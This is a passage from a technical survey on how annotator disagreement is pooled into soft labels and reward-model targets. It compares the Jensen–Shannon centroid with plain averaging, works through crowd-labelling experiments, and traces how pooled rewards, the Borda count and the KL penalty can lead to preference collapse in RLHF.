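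Two answers per person still leave some populations indistinguishable. Tian and colleagues show that t answers per person determine only the first t moments of the population, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a person's probability of choosing A. One answer each gives only the mean, and a second adds the variance. Consider a population in which half the people choose A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and another in which 18 per cent always choose A, 18 per cent always choose B and the rest choose each with equal probability. In both populations, 32 per cent of people would change their answer if asked twice. A third answer doesn't help, because both populations are symmetric around 0.5. With four answers each, 15 per cent of the first population and 24 per cent of the second would split two to two. Their average entropies are 0.50 and 0.44,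 so even three answers per person don't determine the entropy decomposition exactly.

A stable answer also doesn't show why someone holds it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them always misses it. If they were asked to label the same items again, their disagreement would look like a firm difference of opinion. To find such mistakes, Chew and colleagues use a dataset whose annotators explained their labels and, two months later, judged whether labels and explanations, including their own, made sense. If an annotator rejects her earlier reasoning, her label probably wasn't a considered view.

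Developers seldom have the data for any of these checks. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, people rarely rate the same output twice. Ratings of similar questions are an imperfect substitute for repeat ratings. One annotator in their analysis rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a rephrased version at 0, which could reflect indecision or just the change in wording.

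### The same dissenters or different ones

Pooling each question separately loses information about how each annotator's answers relate across questions. Suppose the ten annotators who judged the loan question also judge two responses to someone who asks whether her first novel is ready for publishers. Response A discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and response B tells her bluntly that it isn't. All ten annotators are certain of their choices, and both questions split seven to three. The pooled targets are the same whether the same three people prefer the blunt response both times or the three dissenters on the novel all sided with the majority on the loan.

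| | A on both | A on the loan, B on the novel | B on the loan, A on the novel | B on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dissenters | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Different dissenters | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For each question, the mean is 0.70, the centroid is 0.82 and the residual is 0.179 in both rows. Yet if the assistant gives response A both times, seven people in the first row get what they want twice and three never do, while in the second row four people get it twice and six get it once. Both rows total 14 satisfied preferences. Giving the three consistent dissenters a separate, blunt assistant would satisfy everyone in the first row, but nobody in the second row would prefer that assistant on both questions.

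With three questions, most people can lose most of the time even though the majority wins every vote. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes this result, known as Anscombe's paradox, for five voters. Two of them choose A on all three questions. The other three each choose A on one question, a different one for each person, and B on the other two. A wins every question by three votes to two, but those three voters lose twice. The centroid is 0.66 for A on each question, just as it would be if the same three people had won every time.

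Recording the combinations of answers directly soon becomes impractical, because 20 two-answer questions have more than a million possible combinations. Keeping each person's answers under an anonymous identifier requires only 20 entries per annotator. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) recommends that dataset developers release such records, because even full vote shares don't show systematic differences between annotators.

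Researchers used individual records to measure how well each annotator agreed with the majority label. When labeling short texts for disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) below 0.3. Careless work could explain some of these low scores. In a separate sentiment dataset, Black annotators agreed with the majority slightly less than white annotators did (average kappas of 0.37 and 0.42). The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, but a developer who kept only the pooled targets couldn't have looked for it.

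## What experiments with pooled labels have found

Only one published experiment appears to have trained models on JS centroids of crowd labels. In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested this approach on four language tasks. Their centroids combine the outputs of four labelling methods rather than the distributions of individual annotators.

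### Pooling four versions of the same votes

There are several ways to turn the votes on an item into a soft label, and earlier studies had found none that worked best on every task. Wright and Augenstein used four of them:

- **standard normalization**, which takes the vote shares;
- **softmax**, which raises e to the number of votes for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1;
- **Dawid–Skene**, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's confusion matrix and from it the probability that each answer is the true one;
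- **MACE** (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator answers without attending to the item.

The loan question, with seven votes for A and three for B, shows how much these methods can differ. Softmax gives A e⁷/(e⁷ + e³), or 0.98. If each annotator is right three times in four and A and B start out equally likely, the two statistical models multiply the odds on A by three for each vote for A and divide them by three for each vote for B. A's four-vote lead therefore gives odds of 81 to 1.

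| Label for the ten votes | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.70 |
| Softmax | 0.98 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.99 |
| MACE | 0.99 |
| Mean of these four labels | 0.91 |
| JS centroid of these four labels | 0.95 |

The centroid of the ten votes is 0.82. The centroid of the four labels is much higher because three of the four methods give almost no weight to the votes for B before the labels are pooled. Wright and Augenstein's experiment therefore tests the centroid as a way to reconcile competing estimates of a label rather than disagreeing annotators.

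They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to match the soft labels, and tested it on data from a different source.

| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 pairs, 10 votes each | Pairs from another collection |
| Does a medical sentence state a cause? | 975 sentences, at least 15 votes each | 1,126 sentences from health news and papers |
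| Which part of speech is each word? | 1,000 tweets, at least 5 votes per word | 3,914 newspaper sentences |
| Is a comment toxic? | Comments judged by annotators recruited by identity group | Other comments, judged by a general pool |

Wright and Augenstein scored the models on F1 and uncertainty, averaging each result over 20 training runs with different random seeds. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The uncertainty score is the cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the correct answers, so lower is better. They rescaled each model's confidence before computing this score, so that general overconfidence wouldn't make it worse.

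None of the four labelling methods did well on every task. Softmax labels worked on the entailment and medical tasks but did much worse on toxicity, while the two statistical models showed the opposite pattern. Among models trained only on soft labels, those trained on the centroid had the best or nearly the best F1 on every task, and the best or second-best uncertainty score. A hybrid method, which softens the four distributions before taking their centroid, was slightly better on part-of-speech tagging.

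These results show that the centroid is consistent, but not that it beats a plain average. When the researchers added expert labels to the training, averaging did slightly better than the centroid on toxicity. The most probable answer in each soft label matched the reference answer equally often under both methods, to three decimals.

| Soft label | Entailment | Medical | Parts of speech | Toxicity |
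|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.919 | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.784 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.927 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mean of four methods | 0.927 | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.754 |
| Centroid of four methods | 0.927 | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.754 |

The tie is unsurprising because accuracy depends only on the most probable answer, which is usually the same for the mean and the centroid. If the choice between them affects a trained model, it does so through the probabilities of the other answers. Accuracy also poorly predicted how useful the labels were for training. On toxicity, the vote shares matched the reference answers more often than the Dawid–Skene labels did, but the Dawid–Skene labels produced better classifiers.

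### Does the centroid favour the crowd within the pool?

Wright and Augenstein examined which labelling methods the centroid is closest to. For each method, they measured the JS divergence between its labels and the centroid, and its average JS divergence from the other three methods. The two measures had a correlation of 0.935, so methods that resembled the others also lay close to the centroid. They suggest that this is desirable if the similar methods are representative, but warn of the "potential to ignore disparate views of the data which could be informative".

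Wright's doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), breaks the analysis down by task. The correlations for the centroid range from 0.987 to 0.998, and the plain average has no statistically significant correlation on any task. The difference between the two pools may be smaller than these results suggest, because each correlation presumably rests on only four points, one per labelling method. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the average could have a correlation of 0.9 on every task and still have no entry in the thesis's table.

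A high correlation is also to be expected of any central point. Suppose we measure distance by squared differences and pool M distributions by their mean. Then, for each distribution p in the pool,

average squared distance from p to the others = M/(M − 1) × squared distance from p to the mean + a constant

where the constant is the same for every p. The two distances lie on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1. The figure of 0.935 therefore doesn't show that the centroid neglects outliers any more than the mean does. The loan example is better evidence for the warning. There the vote shares are the outlier at 0.70, and the centroid lies further from them (0.95) than the mean does (0.91).

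### The 2025 version takes a plain average

The journal version, *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025), pools seven labelling methods by a plain average and doesn't mention the centroid. It replaces the medical task with an image-classification task and averages each result over 10 runs instead of 20.

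The three additional methods all estimate how good the annotators are. Wawa weights each annotator's votes by how often she agrees with the majority, and ZeroBasedSkill fits similar weights by least squares. GLAD estimates one ability score for each annotator and one difficulty score for each item. On toxicity, the most subjective of the tasks, the labels gave these results:

| Training label | F1 | Uncertainty score (lower is better) |
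|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 71.06 | 0.472 |
| Vote shares | 68.85 | 0.613 |
| Majority vote | 68.27 | 0.459 |
| Softmax | 68.25 | 0.448 |
| Average of all seven methods | 68.09 | 0.440 |
| Wawa | 67.79 | 0.548 |
| ZeroBasedSkill | 67.40 | 0.546 |
| MACE | 63.97 | 0.467 |
| GLAD | 60.60 | 0.468 |

Wright and Augenstein conclude that developers should avoid methods based on annotator skill or item difficulty when the task is subjective. That makes sense if annotators who often dissent have a different standard of toxicity rather than less skill. But Dawid–Skene, which has the highest F1, also estimates annotators' errors. Its confusion matrix has separate error rates for toxic and harmless comments, so it can represent someone who calls comments toxic more readily than others do. GLAD gives each annotator a single ability score, so it has to treat the same habit as low ability. The results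 may therefore be stronger evidence against reducing annotators to a single score than against modelling them at all.

The ranking of methods also changed between the 2022 and 2025 versions of the experiment. In 2022, MACE labels produced some of the best toxicity classifiers, and soft labels clearly beat a majority vote. In 2025, MACE was second from last, and the majority vote had a slightly higher F1 than the pooled label. The two versions use different software to fit the statistical models, so their scores for these methods aren't strictly comparable.

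The pooled average did better on uncertainty, with the best score on all three text tasks and the fourth best on images. On entailment, its lead over the majority vote was only 0.001, while the scores of individual runs varied by about 0.06. The gain on toxicity is more convincing because it was statistically significant against every other soft label except softmax and Wawa.

The reference answers for toxicity are majority votes from the general pool, so F1 measures agreement with the majority, not whether a model has learned about dissent. Wright and Augenstein therefore also compared each model's predicted probabilities with the vote shares in that pool. Models trained on the pooled average, the vote shares, Wawa or ZeroBasedSkill made predictions that were closer to these shares overall. Dawid–Skene, MACE and softmax produced more predictions that almost exactly matched them, but also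 more that were far off. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement would therefore rank the labels differently from one who wants the highest F1.

### Simple targets against elaborate ones

Researchers have tested in several studies whether a model needs an elaborate label. In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) trained models with cross-entropy on soft labels made directly from crowd votes. These models were more accurate than models trained on majority labels in all three tasks: 80.0 against 77.9 per cent for part-of-speech tagging, 84.9 against 80.4 for photographs of scenes, and 66.6 against 65.7 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their predictions were also much closer to the distribution of human answers.

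*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a larger survey, found limits to that conclusion. Soft labels alone did best on large datasets with many good judgements per item. On other datasets, combining soft and expert labels generally gave the highest accuracy. The ranking of training methods also depended heavily on how one scored them.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, with topics ranging from hate speech to the legal problems of people seeking free advice. The study used six evaluation metrics and, for most datasets, both a small language model and one with 8 billion parameters. Some methods ranked annotators by their agreement with the majority, and others modelled each annotator separately. Three methods optimised a soft metric during training, which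 scores how well the predicted probabilities match the vote shares. One of these three metrics was the JS divergence.

Two of the simplest methods did best. One trains on every vote as a separate example, and the other trains with cross-entropy on the vote shares. Both substantially beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Even when scored on the metric that a competing method had trained on, they matched or beat that method in 23 of 26 cases. The JS objective generally did well, but not as well as these two methods.

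Kurniawan and colleagues use the vote shares as the target of their JS objective, so they do not test the centroid, which results only from a JS loss on separate votes. Still, cross-entropy did better than the JS objective even though it is neither bounded nor symmetric. This weakens one possible argument for JS methods, that a divergence with those two properties is better to train with.

Training on separate votes leads in theory to the same prediction as training on the vote shares, but the study's 8-billion-parameter model did better with separate votes on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. Training longer on the vote shares didn't close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from being free to fit one vote at a time. Using separate votes makes the ChaosNLI training set 100 times as large.

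Their analysis of metrics matters for any future test of the centroid. If people are evenly split and a model predicts (0.2, 0.8), the prediction scores above 0.9 out of 1 on a metric based on JS divergence, but only 0.7 on soft accuracy, which adds up the overlap between the two distributions. The JS-based score would also hide most of the difference between the two pools. For a 7 to 3 vote, a model that predicted the centroid's 0.82 instead of 0.70 would have a JS score of 0.99 and a soft accuracy of 0.88.

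### JS losses and mislabelled images

The older evidence for JS losses comes from work on wrong labels. Englesson and Azizpour corrupted the labels of two image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). For scattered errors, they replaced a fraction of the labels with categories drawn at random. For concentrated errors, they changed labels from one category to a particular other one, so that some trucks were labelled as automobiles. The table gives the percentage of test images that the trained classifiers labelled correctly.

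| Corrupted labels | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, JS | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 95.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| 40%, scattered | 87.7 | 93.0 | 55.8 | 71.1 |
| 60%, scattered | 82.0 | 89.6 | 44.4 | 64.4 |
| 40%, concentrated | 87.1 | 88.0 | 49.5 | 49.4 |

The JS loss helps a great deal when errors are scattered, but hardly at all with 40 per cent concentrated errors. The centroid's formula for hard votes suggests why. With 40 per cent scattered errors in CIFAR-10, a truck is labelled correctly 64 per cent of the time, because some of the randomly drawn labels are correct, and it gets each of the nine wrong labels 4 per cent of the time. The centroid of these labels gives "truck" a probability above 0.999. With 40 per cent concentrated errors, 60 per cent of the labels are "truck" and 40 per cent are "automobile", and the centroid gives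 "truck" a probability of only 0.66. These values assume equal weights in the JS divergence, and a real classifier won't reach them exactly, but the contrast fits the results.

When annotators compare two responses, all dissenting votes go to the same answer, as with concentrated errors. The large gains under scattered errors are therefore a poor guide to preference data, even if we assume that dissenting votes are errors.

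Englesson and Azizpour also tested the JS loss on a collection of web images in which about 20 per cent of the labels have naturally occurring errors. It raised accuracy from 70.7 to 74.6 per cent. Such gains depend on the weight π in the divergence. On CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent scattered errors, validation accuracy was 70.0 per cent at a weight of 0.1, 71.5 per cent at 0.5 and 55.3 per cent at 0.9, where the classifier learned too slowly.

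### The missing experiment on preferences

All these results come from classification, and no published reward model appears to use the JS centroid. The nearest practice is training on soft labels made from several annotators' votes, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. For AI judges, *Judging with Confidence* treats the mean of several annotators' votes as an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with variance inversely proportional to the number of annotators. The mean is therefore the natural baseline for testing the centroid.

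Such a test could start with a few thousand pairs of chatbot responses and 20 annotators for each pair. Every annotator would vote and state the probability that she would choose the same response again. Ten annotators would supply the training labels, and the other ten would be held out to score the reward model on prompts it had not seen. Every panel should be the same size, because the centroid moves towards the majority as panels grow.

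The researchers would train copies of one reward model on different targets:

- the separate votes;
- the mean of the votes;
- the centroid of the votes;
- the mean of the stated probabilities;
- the centroid of the stated probabilities;
- a sharpened mean, which doubles the log odds of the vote share.

All copies should use cross-entropy, so that only the target differs, and about 20 random seeds, as in Wright and Augenstein's experiment. The comparison includes the sharpened mean because, with two responses and hard votes, the centroid depends only on the vote share. The centroid multiplies the log odds of that share by 1.7 for a 6 to 4 split, 2.0 for 8 to 2 and 2.8 for 9 to 1. If the centroid beat the mean but not the sharpened mean, the benefit would come from making labels more extreme, which can be done without the JS divergence.

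Researchers should measure cross-entropy on the held-out votes, soft accuracy, and the share of votes in which the model scores the preferred response higher. They should also report each measure separately for annotators who often dissent, because the overall average could improve while the model got worse for them.

On clean data, the mean should win on cross-entropy. If 70 per cent of the population prefers A, predicting 0.70 costs 0.61 per vote on average and predicting 0.82 costs 0.65. The centroid has a better chance when some votes are careless, so the researchers should repeat the training after replacing a fifth of the votes with coin tosses. In large panels, the targets would then be as follows:

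| True share for A | Share after the coin tosses (mean) | Centroid of the corrupted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The mean is closer to the real preferences when the majority is 70 per cent, and the centroid is slightly closer when it is 90 per cent. So even with careless votes, which method is more accurate would depend on how lopsided the real preferences are.

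Comparing the methods on the stated probabilities would be most informative, because the centroid then depends on which annotators are certain. If it still failed to beat the mean and the sharpened mean, there would be little reason to compute it for reward training.

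## What happens when the pooled target becomes a single reward

For a single pair of responses, a reward model can reproduce any pooled target strictly between 0 and 1, so converting the target to scores loses no information beyond what pooling already lost. A target of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite score gap. On the loan question, the gap is 0.85 for the linear pool and 1.49 for the centroid.

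With three responses, a single reward may not be able to match every pairwise target. Each response has only one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The gaps implied by the three targets don't always add up this way.

### A cycle that disappears from the scores

Suppose a third response to the loan question, C, suggests lending the brother half the money. Three equally large groups of annotators hold these firm rankings:

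- A first, then B, then C;
- B first, then C, then A;
- C first, then A, then B.

Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match the linear pool, the reward model would need a score gap of 0.69 in each comparison. But the gaps a − b, b − c and c − a always add up to zero, so they can't all be 0.69. If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the data are symmetric across the three responses, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the reward model predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the vote shares exactly.

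The pairwise targets were enough to recover exactly how the annotators disagreed. Any ranking of the three responses without ties agrees with either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three vote shares add up to 2, so every annotator must agree with two of the statements. Only the three rankings above meet this condition, and the shares are all two thirds only if the three groups are equally large. The equal scores don't preserve this information, and annotators with no preference among the responses would produce the same scores.

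The centroid has the same problem. Its target for a 2 to 1 split is 0.77, so all three score gaps would have to be 1.19, and the best-fitting scores are again equal. Its three targets also add up to 2.30, which no group of people with consistent rankings could produce. The centroid pools each pair separately, so its targets may be incompatible even when the votes are compatible.

The scores also depend on which comparisons the developer collects. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, the linear pool's best-fitting scores become 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A now ranks first, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

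### Scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a model that can give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

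If we ignore the penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the best fit, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

The response with the highest average win rate may lose to another response head to head. Suppose 13 of 20 annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and the other seven rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 65 per cent of the votes against each rival. B wins 35 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its average is higher, at 67.5 per cent.

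| Response | Average target, linear pool | Score, linear pool | Average target, centroid | Score, centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| B | 0.675 | 0.08 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| C | 0.175 | −1.51 | 0.13 | −2.11 |

The linear pool puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. The centroid puts A first, because it raises A's target from 0.65 to 0.74 in both of A's comparisons but cannot raise B's target against C, where the annotators are unanimous. So the pooling rule can change which response the language model learns to give. Which result is better depends on what the developer wants. A is the majority's favourite, but seven people rank it last, while nobody ranks B last.

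The Borda count can also differ from average utility, which accounts for how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises school students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information raises utility by 10 units for the 20 per cent of users who need it and lowers it by 1 unit for everyone else. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users vote 8 to 2 against it. The linear pool gives a gap of 1.39 in favour of leaving it out, and the centroid doubles that to 2.78.

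Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings agree if people's departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about most other content. Majority support for the response with the higher average utility does not guarantee agreement. In one of their constructions, the majority prefers that response in every pair, but the learned scores put two responses in the wrong order.

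They tested the theorem on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered a is worth a to everyone if a is below 0.8. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth 2a in half the judgements and nothing in the other half. Average utility therefore keeps rising across the whole scale, but the Borda count falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned scores followed the Borda count.

The standard theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to appear. When some responses appear more often than others, wins against them count for more. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how much this could matter on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer and varied how often the answers appeared in comparisons. Some choice of frequencies changed the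 Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

The theorem assumes a separate score for every response and unlimited data. Real reward models must predict scores for texts that weren't in their training data, and Zhang and colleagues measured what happens to disagreement when they do. Both datasets in their study keep every annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators rated each pair as a tie or one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

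Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which everyone expressed only a tie or a slight preference. The causes included length, ambiguous requests, errors, formatting (20 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 32 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases), taste in creative writing (14 and 22 per cent) and technical depth (10 per cent in both). In MultiPref, another 20 per cent involved two refusals with different wording or tone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Classifying the causes was partly a matter of judgement, and three of the authors agreed only moderately in their classifications (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

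They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version learned from majority labels and another from every vote as a separate example, which amounts to using the linear pool. The table shows the average probability each Bradley–Terry model gave to the response it scored higher, on pairs it wasn't trained on.

| Annotators' judgements | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
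|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejects the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators disagree | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Training on all votes lowered the models' confidence about equally on pairs that annotators agreed on and pairs they disputed. In MultiPref, the model trained this way was slightly more confident about the strongest clashes than about the agreed pairs. If four annotators split evenly, their linear pool is 0.5, but the average prediction for strong clashes was 0.69. The soft labels recorded the disagreement, but the models failed to predict it for new pairs. A better pooling rule would not solve this, because the model still has to recognize from the text alone which responses will divide people.

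Zhang and colleagues instead predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Their model outputs a mean and a variance to describe how the response's reward varies across annotators. For a pair, it computes the distribution of the difference between the two rewards. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training lowers the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of these categories and the annotators' answers. The model can then mark a pair as divisive by giving both responses the same mean but high variances. The design builds on an earlier one by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

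Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than another pair. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models, with a small score gap taken as the sign of a dispute, were right 44 to 49 per cent of the time. The new model reached 62 per cent on MultiPref and 58 per cent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did. A related model that predicts the distribution of the 1 to 5 scores reached 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. Despite these improvements, a developer who used such a model to filter out disputed pairs would still miss many of them.

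The problem remains when a language model replaces the annotators. An AI judge named a winner in 74 per cent of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73 per cent of the agreed ones. The researchers also used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred compliance.

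### From a score gap to a policy

The last step turns scores into behaviour. For one prompt, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, ref)

where r(y) is the score of response y, and ref is the reference policy, the earlier copy of the language model. We can find the best policy without trying any others. Define

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

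β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. For two responses, it follows that

log odds of A in the policy = log odds of A in the reference + (score gap)/β

If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the first term on the right is zero. The table shows how often the optimal policy would then choose A over B on the loan question.

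| β | Linear pool (gap 0.85) | Centroid (gap 1.49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.9999997 |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the pooled target, so the choice of pool affects how often users see each response. At β = 0.1, the policy gives B about once in 4,800 answers with the linear pool and once in 3 million with the centroid. Few users would notice the difference. The three annotators who preferred B have almost no influence in either case, although the linear pool matched their share exactly.

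Choosing the centroid has the same effect on this question as choosing a smaller β. The centroid with β = 1 gives the same policy as the linear pool with β = 0.57. But the equivalent β depends on the split, so a developer can't undo the centroid's shift towards the majority with a single change to β.

When β is small, the order of the rewards matters much more than the size of the gap between them. In the example with 13 and seven annotators, the linear pool puts B ahead of A by only 0.08. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the policy chooses B 68 per cent of the time. The centroid puts A ahead instead, and the policy then chooses A 98 per cent of the time. A small β also amplifies the effects of accidents in data collection. In the three-way cycle, collecting twice as many comparisons of A and B gave A a lead of 0.13 over C. At β = 0.1, the policy then chooses A 75 per cent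 of the time, C 20 per cent and B 5 per cent.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of minority preferences. In their simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51 per cent of people prefer one response and the reward model captures this perfectly. The policy with the highest average reward then always gives that response. With a penalty of β = 0.1, they find that any preference above 70 per cent becomes more than 99 per cent, which agrees with the table. They add that a learned reward model is often inaccurate, and that β may then help by correcting the scale of its scores.

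Their main concern is the reference model. Even at β = 1, the policy matches the reward model's preferences only if the reference gives the two responses equal probability. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. The policy then produces A 37 per cent of the time with the linear pool and 53 per cent with the centroid. With the linear pool, the policy therefore favours B even though seven of ten annotators rejected it, so the reference can suppress a majority preference as well as a minority one.

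Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. They suggest that length may be responsible, because a text's probability is a product with one factor per token. Any one careful answer about the loan would be far less probable than two blunt sentences. But there are also many more ways to write a careful answer. If all of them had the same score, their total reference probability would be what matters to users, and the split between careful and blunt answers as groups may be much less lopsided.

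To remove this bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r(y)). On the loan question, a policy trained on the linear pool would then give A 70 per cent of the time, whatever the reference model. The first version made OPT-1.3B produce mostly unnatural text, because nearly all possible token strings are meaningless and the entropy term rewarded those too. A second version applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model. It reduced the KL divergence between the policy's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method matches the policy to the reward model rather than to the annotators, so if the reward model learned from centroids, the policy's target would be 0.82.

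*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. The formula for π* allows both explanations, since ref(y) carries over the reference model's bias and the exponent r(y)/β exaggerates differences in reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference can produce, and treats this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak for a minority, because a policy that gives the minority's preferred answer once in 3 million responses still satisfies it.

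In practice, the trained model may also end up further from the minority's preferences than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers language models that cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. When β is small, a slightly higher average reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference, so training tends to favour a narrow policy with a high reward over a more varied one. The paper makes this qualitative prediction for rewards of 0 or 1, but the same trade-off applies to a learned score.

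### What a single reward costs a divided population

Three papers work out how badly a single reward can serve people who want different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide people into groups, each with its own preferences and its own Bradley–Terry reward. Ordinary reward training fits the linear pool of the groups' preferences, and they prove a lower bound on how far the resulting reward's parameters must be from those of group u:

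distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how much more its preferences differ from those of a comparison group than any other group's do. The result requires ε to be positive and the reward to be a weighted sum of fixed features whose overall size is at most D. With only two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 1 if the groups are certain of opposite answers. In that case, the factor ε(1 − η) on the loan question is 0.7 for the three dissenters and 0.3 for the seven in the majority.

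A second theorem concerns the policy. It compares the policy trained on the single reward with one trained for group u alone, and scores both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The single-reward policy falls short by at least

λ ε(1 − η) / (64 β² L D²)

where λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the optimization problem. The shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or β decreases. The exact form deserves some caution. The proof sketch bounds the shortfall by the square of the difference in rewards, which would suggest the square of ε(1 − η) instead of its first power.

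Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but part of the shortfall would exist under any training method, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups with opposite wishes. Their experiment, which shows the effect of pooling more directly, used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' sizes.

| Majority to minority | Reward model's accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
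|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

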